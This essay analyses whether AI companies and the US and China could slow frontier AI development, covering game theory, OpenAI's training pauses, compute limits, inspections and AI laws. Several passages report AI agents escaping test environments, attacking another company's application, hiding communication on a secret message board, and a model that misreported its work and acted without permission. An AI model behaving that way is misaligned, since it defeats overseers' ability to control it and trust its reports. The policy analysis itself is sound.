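The last row shows the effect of a government penalty of 2 on racing. Slowing down is then better whatever the rival does, because a company scores 3 instead of 2 if its rival slows down and 0 instead of −1 if its rival races. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the government caught every offender. If it caught only half of them, a penalty of 2 would lower the average payoff from racing by 1, and a company would do equally well by racing or slowing down.

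Companies can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma without a government if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each of two companies slows down as long as the other does, but races in every round after the other has raced. A company that breaks this arrangement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If the probability of a further round is always *w*, the expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so keeping to the arrangement is better when *w* is above one third. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company expects a single round to give it a permanent lead, as some people expect recursive self-improvement to do.

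### Which game fits the leading companies?

AI company leaders often describe preferences that fit a stag hunt better than "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which is what Axios called the companies' situation in July. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jakub Pachocki thinks "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

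Whether a company is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is, so two executives with the same commercial interests can be in different games if they disagree about the danger. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 4 if it goes well and −6 if the company loses control of its AI, while the other payoffs stay the same. If the probability of losing control is *r*, the expected payoff of racing alone is 4 − 10*r*. At 5% that is 3.5, more than the 3 for slowing down together, so the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% it is 2, so the company is in a stag hunt. The game changes at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

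An executive can sincerely fear AI and want everyone to slow down, but still keep racing. In a stag hunt, a company does better by racing if it expects its rivals to race, and that expectation is hard to avoid when there are several rivals. If a company has four rivals and benefits from slowing down only if all of them do, each must be about 84% likely to slow down for the chance that all four do to reach 50%. If each is 80% likely to slow down, that chance is only 41%.

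The leading companies probably don't all have the same payoffs. A company that is behind has more to gain from racing while the leader waits. In a stag hunt, one company known to prefer racing can lead the others to race too. But a government doesn't have to find out which game the companies are in, because a reliably enforced penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in both.

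### The 2023 pause letter

The idea of competing to build the safer machine first predates the current race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022) described it as one response to the fear that someone else will build a machine that destroys humanity. Another is to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second option was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration.

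Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause. The New York Times, quoted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*, reported that more than 1,000 people from technology and research had initially signed. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The signatories described AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". Longterm Wiki's *Should We Pause AI Development?* reports that more than 33,000 people eventually signed, and that all the major AI companies carried on regardless. Musk launched a new competitor, xAI, later that year.

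The letter's failure does not show whether the companies ignored it because they preferred to race, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because the signatures gave them no reason to think their rivals would stop, as in a stag hunt. None of those three signatories ran a company that then had a frontier model. In 2026 the people asking for a slowdown include the heads of such companies, which makes it more plausible that others would follow. But a public appeal still gives nobody a way to check whether a company has slowed down, or to punish one that has not.

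### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's behaviour since July is the best evidence of what a company will do alone. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, though it soon restored more limited access. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward.) OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

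OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with 120 units of computing power would therefore spend 20 on monitoring and have 100 left for the work itself, while a rival of the same size that did no monitoring could use all 120.

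A second problem came up on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has such abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the safeguards were in place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

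On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment again. It sent questions to a public chatbot through an internet address lookup service it had access to. This was the first escape OpenAI had reported since improving its security in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 25 September the company again paused training of its most advanced models. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

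During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved a finished model. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, in October. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects, as Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September:

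- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
- It exceeded its authority more often. It pressed ahead without asking permission and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain links the improvement to the second fault. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the July incident, so the decision to delay the model suggests that OpenAI had learned from it.

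OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate protections for three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI confines models to closed test environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it must also guard against customer misuse. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

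### A later product or slower progress?

In a personal essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee argues for *capability restraint*, which means holding back the capabilities themselves. This is different from delaying a release, because a company that withholds a finished model while it trains a better one does not give its safety researchers time to catch up.

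By this standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra mainly delayed a product. OpenAI had already finished the model and planned to work on the safety of future models that it expected to be more capable. Customers waited until November instead of October for a new flagship. Shelving Astra protected them from a deceptive model and probably cost OpenAI revenue, but it did not stop the company from learning how to build a stronger one.

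OpenAI's two pauses in training did slow capabilities, though not for long. They took up about six of the 17 weeks between the disclosure of the incident on 21 July and 17 November. If OpenAI had made no progress during the pauses and nothing else had changed, it would have lost about 35% of its progress over that period. With the same pauses, a company working at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates Anthropic is, would still have advanced about 1.3 times as fast as before.

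The true loss could be larger, because OpenAI's biggest planned run stayed on hold after the first pause ended, or smaller, because researchers can prepare experiments while they wait and run them afterwards. On 8 September, three weeks after describing its slowdown, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, a sign that work had continued at a high level.

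In both games, a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff, yet OpenAI did so twice. The payoffs leave out the harm another break-in would do to the company, including angry customers, investigations and lawsuits. Avoiding that harm can make a short pause worthwhile even if no rival joins in. This supports Mark Zuckerberg's view that every company has its own incentive to train models safely. But that incentive covers only the company's own losses. OpenAI resumed training once it had repaired its security, although Pachocki had written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

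### Who backed the September call?

Several of Amodei's competitors welcomed the slowdown he proposed in September, but they promised much less than he had asked for. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their responses:

| Executive | Response | Commitment or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should stay rapid but be "slower than it otherwise could be" | Committed OpenAI to admitting embedded evaluators |
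| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", though the details need work | Had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, to develop tests |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Had suggested that competitors test one another's models for a week or two |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators | Wanted other countries, fields and universities to share control |

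Only Altman's response included a firm new commitment by a company, and evaluators alone do not slow development. OpenAI had also promised to develop common standards with other frontier companies "with or without government support". *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that by mid-September Altman was saying OpenAI was already collaborating with Anthropic and Google. None of the four executives named a maximum rate of progress or a date to start slowing down. Their support makes a stag hunt more plausible, but it gives a competitor little to rely on when deciding whether to delay a training run.

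Musk's suggestion has an advantage over self-assessment, because competitors have a reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, since delaying a rival's model helps their own.

Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that Meta and its competitors can each take the necessary precautions, and that they already face "significant liability" for harm. Liability is a good incentive when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay for it, but a weak one when the damage would far exceed the company's assets, since the company cannot lose more than it has. Huang thinks market forces are enough, but customers cannot punish a company for risks that they don't know about or that fall mostly on other people.

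### Could a company simply stop?

Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly, because both are racing towards self-improving AI. Nobody forces them to race, and OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop training without a law or an agreement. The companies answer that if one of them paused alone, a competitor would take the lead and build the same dangerous systems, perhaps less carefully.

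This answer is weaker for accidents than for the race as a whole. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and such agents can't attack anyone once OpenAI stops running them, whichever company leads. Each company can therefore prevent its own accidents by stopping, but it can't keep a rival from building a more dangerous model. If two companies are level and one stops, the frontier will keep moving at the other's pace.

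A company that is ahead also has more choice than the answer suggests. If it led by three months, it could pause for three months to work on safety before the next company caught up. OpenAI may not have much of a lead, however. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the ranking leaves out models the companies have not released.

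If companies really cannot stop alone, they should want rules that bind everybody. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, doubts that they do. He accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, and a company can reasonably prefer one national law to many state laws. But until Congress passes one, defeating a state's audit proposal leaves companies racing without the kind of check that OpenAI says it wants.

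The companies have a legitimate reason to involve the government. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so executives who privately arranged a joint slowdown might be breaking the law. This is a good argument for seeking permission to coordinate, but it does not explain why a company would oppose audits.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November, Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on definite limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. In a stag hunt, such rules could help by letting each company know what to expect of the others. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", a disadvantage that shared rules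 are meant to remove.

To measure progress, they suggest *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text consists of *N* words or parts of words, and the model gave the *i*th of them a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it. The perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. At one in five, its perplexity is 5. A lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is exact and takes little compute, but companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and count its parts in the same way. It can also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which may make a model much better at hacking or research but no better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes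 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI could make the offer more convincing without waiting for a law by publishing a limit and promising to stop there if Anthropic, Google and its other main rivals make the same promise. A rival in a stag hunt would have good reason to accept, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to refuse, or to accept and then cheat. The promise would therefore be most useful if outsiders could measure every company's unreleased models, including OpenAI's.

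## Could the United States and China agree on a slowdown and check it?

A promise among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not bind companies in China, and the Trump administration gives this as a reason not to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

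### The risk of going first

Bessent's objection holds even if Chinese leaders are cautious. They could want a joint slowdown and still fear that American companies would carry on in secret, and American officials have the same fear about China. Training runs happen inside buildings, on the same kinds of chips that serve customers, so a country that kept its promise might learn that the other had cheated only when the other used what it had built. If a lead in AI matters as much as Bessent thinks, even a small chance of being cheated could outweigh the benefits of slowing down.

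How good the checks must be depends on how big the American lead is. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best released American ones, and American companies have stronger models they have not released. China's chips are further behind. Bessent said they are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending American restrictions on chip sales at the time.

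Suppose the American lead is six months and China secretly continues at its old speed. China catches up in six months if the United States stops completely, and in 12 if the United States only halves its speed. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering the secret work, their chance of finding it before China catches up is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, during a pause and 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%, during the slowdown. Verification, meaning each side's checks that the other is keeping the agreement, can therefore be imperfect as long as it is likely to detect cheating before the lead disappears. However, China would probably catch up sooner than in this example, because a follower that can copy usually moves faster than the leader it copies.

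Collins (2026), in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, reports that Chinese officials called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had given them grounds for suspicion by arguing that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Guo attacked the motives behind the appeals, which is different from refusing a limit that binds both countries. Nobody has found out whether China would accept such a limit, because President Trump does not want to slow down either. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way".

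China might gain from some limits. A shared ceiling on capability would let Chinese companies catch up, so the United States could find it harder to accept than China would. China would have more reason to reject a limit on the rate of progress, because it would preserve the American lead.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, report that Bessent was open to discussing shared risks with the Chinese eight days after he said they would not pause. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it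 is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The channel can only carry warnings about things the sender has noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's application, and OpenAI didn't discover the attack for ten days.

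The two governments also described their agreement differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such differences do no harm in a press release, but a treaty would require both governments to define terms such as "training run" the same way.

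Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but the AI commitment Bessent described the day after the meeting concerned military use.

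Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

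Nothing in these agreements slows AI development. The military commitment restricts which decisions people may leave to an AI system, however capable the system is. Sharing test methods could help later, because the two governments would have to agree on how to measure a model's capabilities before they could agree to limit them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

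On the economy, Xi said in Shenzhen that more industries should use AI. A slowdown need not prevent this, because companies could still use existing models under a limit on training new ones.

### What could the two countries limit?

The easiest thing to limit is training compute. If *N* chips each perform *s* calculations a second at full speed, and run at a fraction *u* of that speed for *t* seconds, the total number of calculations is

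C = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of full speed, performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ calculations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10²⁶ calculations therefore needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can work out the largest model it could have trained.

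An agreement could also restrict other parts of AI development:

| Limit on | What inspectors would check | How a country might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for each training run | Chip numbers, records of computing jobs, electricity use | Better algorithms, or one run disguised as several |
| Total number of chips | Makers' production and sales records, compared with declared data centres | Undeclared factories or stockpiles |
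| Share of compute used for training | What each group of chips is doing | Training that looks like ordinary use |
| Automated AI research | Logs of agents' work, and who started each training run | Research on undeclared computers |
| Capability | The results of an agreed test on each new model | Abilities the test misses, or hidden models |

Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wants no more than 5% of AI computing power to go into training. Grayson reported that, under his proposal, either an existing body or an international agency similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, would monitor the chips to enforce this limit. Countries use CERN to do research together, so the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, is a closer model for monitoring chips.

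Coxon's limit is attractive because companies could still use 95% of their computing power to serve customers. A company that now puts half of its compute into training would have to cut that share tenfold. At least Anthropic can already produce the relevant figures, since its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how it allocates compute. Someone outside the company would still need to check them.

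Defining "training" would be difficult. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning use chips in much the same way as its answers to customers. A company could also use part of its 95% to run agents that do AI research. The agency would have to count both as training, so it would need to see what the chips are producing as well as how busy they are.

Limiting training to a percentage of each country's compute also favours whoever has the most chips. If American companies had five times as many as Chinese ones, they could put five times as much compute into training for as long as the agreement lasted. China would have reason to demand the same fixed ceiling for everyone, which would let it catch up.

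### Why a compute limit leaks

The two main ingredients of a better model are compute and *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

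Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A developer can then match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Suppose an agreement cuts training compute tenfold. After *t* years, better algorithms multiply the value of the remaining compute by 6ᵗ, so developers are back where they started when

6ᵗ = 10, or *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

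Companies would make up a tenfold cut in about 15 months and even a hundredfold cut in about 31, because the gains compound. A limit on the share of compute used for training would last less time if companies keep buying chips. If a company doubled its total compute every year, its training allowance would double too, and it would make up a tenfold cut in 11 months.

This calculation assumes that the limit does not slow the research behind the gains, but researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of that compute, in line with Ajeya Cotra's analysis of Anthropic's speed-up, a tenfold cut would slow discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Developers would then need 49 months to make up for the limit instead of 15.

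On the other hand, sixfold a year may be out of date. Ho and colleagues published their estimate before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. If algorithmic efficiency also improves twice as fast, developers get two sixfold gains in a year, or 36-fold. The time it takes to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute then varies widely:

| Gain in efficiency before the limit | Experiments keep all their compute | Experiments also lose nine tenths of it |
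|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 15 months | 49 months |
| 36-fold a year | 8 months | 24 months |

The design of the limit therefore matters at least as much as its size. A ceiling on each training run is easy to check but lets companies run any number of small experiments. A limit on all training, such as Coxon's, would also cover those experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports the longer estimates. Agents that choose experiments better than people do would shorten the estimates.

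An imperfect limit can still be worth having. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and several of the figures in the table fall in that range. But to hold capabilities steady for longer, governments would have to divide the limit by six every year, from 10²⁶ calculations to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

They could instead limit capability directly, as Altman and Brockman propose. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of *pretraining loss* since GPT-3.5 and suggested basing such limits on loss and other measurements. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 5 is a loss of 1.6. Any improvement in prediction lowers the loss, whether it comes from more chips or a better algorithm, so a limit on loss would also cover better algorithms,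 the main way around a limit on chips.

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's record too, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. But it would be practical between rival countries, because a foreign inspector could run the model on an agreed text and leave with a single number, without learning anything about how the company built the model.

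### Inspectors inside the companies

Checking a limit on automated research requires someone who can see the research. Choussat and Khoja propose a way to do this in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary published eight days after the employees' open letter. Many sceptics assume that a treaty must wait for devices that can report what a chip is doing without revealing trade secrets. A government determined to cheat could attack such devices, for example by extracting their secret keys or using lasers to change bits of data. Choussat and Khoja think that human inspectors could do the work now, in what they call "whole-lab inspection":

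1. American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier companies and data centres of both countries. They can examine equipment and question employees.
2. They can read, but not alter, each company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of this information.
3. AI agents search the records for possible violations, and the inspectors investigate what the agents find.
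4. To restrict automated research, the inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute. They can also limit how long agents work alone and make sure that no AI system starts a training run by itself.
5. To restrict the training that follows pretraining, they measure how much more capable it makes a model. They can allow training for safety or medicine and forbid training that greatly raises general capabilities.

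Inspectors with this much access would see better algorithms in the code and the logs, so they would not have to use compute to estimate progress. A company would also find it very hard to hide a large training run from them, since they could see all its computing jobs.

Automated research would be harder to police. In May, when OpenAI's staff had full access to its systems, some of them saw an agent using the secret message board. The company still did not discover the attack until 19 July, though nobody there was trying to hide it. METR's small team needed eleven weeks to study one question at one cooperative company. A permanent inspectorate would need far more people, with enough expertise to tell safety research from capability research. It should also avoid searching records with a company's own agents, one option Choussat and Khoja suggest, because it may be investigating those agents.

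Trade secrets are the bigger political problem. Whole-lab inspection would let Chinese officials read the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public report. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspection would change little because such secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, describe breakthroughs on company Slack channels and publish research, and governments can bribe insiders or break into computers.

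That reply goes too far, because a spy takes risks to get fragments, while an inspector could search everything. A better reply is that a shared limit makes secrets less valuable. A Chinese company that learned how to train a stronger model could not use the method while American inspectors were watching. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides would keep what they had learned, and the leader would probably have given away more. Limits that inspectors can check with chip counts or a single test score are less effective, but a government could accept them without taking that risk.

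Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States begin by slowing its own companies and offering China a reciprocal audit. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside American companies could do much of the domestic work. They write that if China refused, the United States could still slow Chinese development through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, and that China could do the same to the United States. They warn that retaliatory sabotage could lead to a wider conflict, which is one of the dangers the slowdown is meant to prevent.

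### Hidden chips and open models

Inspections of declared data centres would not reveal undeclared ones. The usual proposal for finding those is to count chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so auditors could compare those companies' production and sales with the chips in declared data centres. They could then use satellite images and electricity records to look for any missing chips.

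Even a small undeclared share of the world's chips could be enough for a secret project. If the world had ten million chips like those in the example above, and 99% of them were in large data centres, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the other 1% would be 100,000 chips. That is more than three times the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, although somebody would first have to bring enough of them together.

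Better algorithms make this problem worse. The next table shows what a secret project would need to match the same model in later years if efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year. It assumes a 100-day run and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Time | Calculations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 43 megawatts |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
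| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.2 megawatts |

A site that draws 43 megawatts is hard to hide from anyone who can read electricity records, but one that draws 1.2 megawatts looks like many other commercial buildings.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user concluded from Kaplan's figures that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to build dangerous models, or may already be. This would undermine plans such as *Plan A*, in which companies publish their algorithms and governments rely on watching the large data centres. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models and that the largest may have used more compute. That is a fair correction, but it would add little time. If the largest took ten times as much, sixfold gains would bring the requirement down to 10²⁶ in the same 15 months.

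American export controls may protect the American lead, but they may also make an agreement harder to verify by making Chinese chips harder to count. The best chip that Nvidia can sell to China under licence is the H200, its second tier, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. The US government can demand Nvidia's sales records, but counting chips made in Chinese factories would require China's permission to inspect the factories.

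No treaty can recall an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once thousands of people have copied it. Its users can train it further or have it do research out of inspectors' sight. The best open-weight models are Chinese. A limit on frontier training would at least keep the problem from growing quickly, because a company can't publish a model it hasn't trained. Governments could also forbid companies to publish models above an agreed capability. Everyone would see a violation, but by then people would have copied the model.

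Open models also help with verification. American researchers can download a Chinese model and test it without asking permission. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the United States would know less about how far behind those companies were.

### The nuclear precedent

Choussat and Khoja compare their proposal to nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Collins that AI was entering "an atomic arms race moment", and that the consequences of the nuclear race had become so serious that competing nations eventually began to discuss limits. The nuclear precedent shows that governments can accept inspection without trusting each other, but each must fear an unlimited race more than it fears the inspectors.

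Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways, since both are hard to make and dangerous projects need a lot of them. But unlike uranium, chips become six times as useful every year. A stolen model can also be copied onto any number of suitable computers, unlike a stolen warhead. Nuclear inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, but inspectors checking a ban on automated research would have to read the research. AI companies also use their chips to run models for millions of customers, whereas nuclear missiles had no comparable commercial use.

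AI and nuclear agreements may differ most in the consequences of cheating. Under the nuclear treaties, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, enough to retaliate even if the other had hidden a few dozen. Bessent believes a Chinese lead in AI would outweigh everything else. If he is right, a small violation could decide the outcome, and an AI agreement would need stricter checks than the nuclear treaties had. One expert told CNA that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

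The nuclear treaties also took a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and accepted inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987. The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Even if they agreed to inspections just two years later, a training run that now needs 29,000 chips might by then need about 800.

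## What would the proposed laws allow governments to stop?

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a treaty with China, which may be years away. The AI laws already in force mostly require developers to publish plans and report accidents, and only the European Union's lets officials order a company to withdraw a model. Three bills in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow.

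### The laws already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and must publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

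SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt the training or release of a model. If a company's plan rules out releasing a model that fails a certain test, releasing one anyway breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the penalty covers. The company can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

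New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires safety plans, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't let the state halt training or release either. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbade the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024, and the law the state later adopted left it out.

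Illinois has since passed a law too. All three state laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety plans.

The state laws may not cover some of the most important models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but by Jared Kaplan's figures, some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change such definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance across the United States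 and abroad.

Newsom has appointed Rob Reich, the political scientist on the Stanford panel, to his AI advisory group. Reich can press there for the public oversight that the panelists recommended, but an adviser cannot block a model, and Newsom leaves office in January.

The definition of an incident also has gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early federal draft. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the deception might be the only reason a developer would have to report a similar attack.

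The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, so a more efficient training method does not automatically free a company from them.

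Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model and require the company to make it safer, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can remove a dangerous model from the European market, but it cannot stop a company in California from training that model or using it to build the next one.

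### What the White House does without a new law

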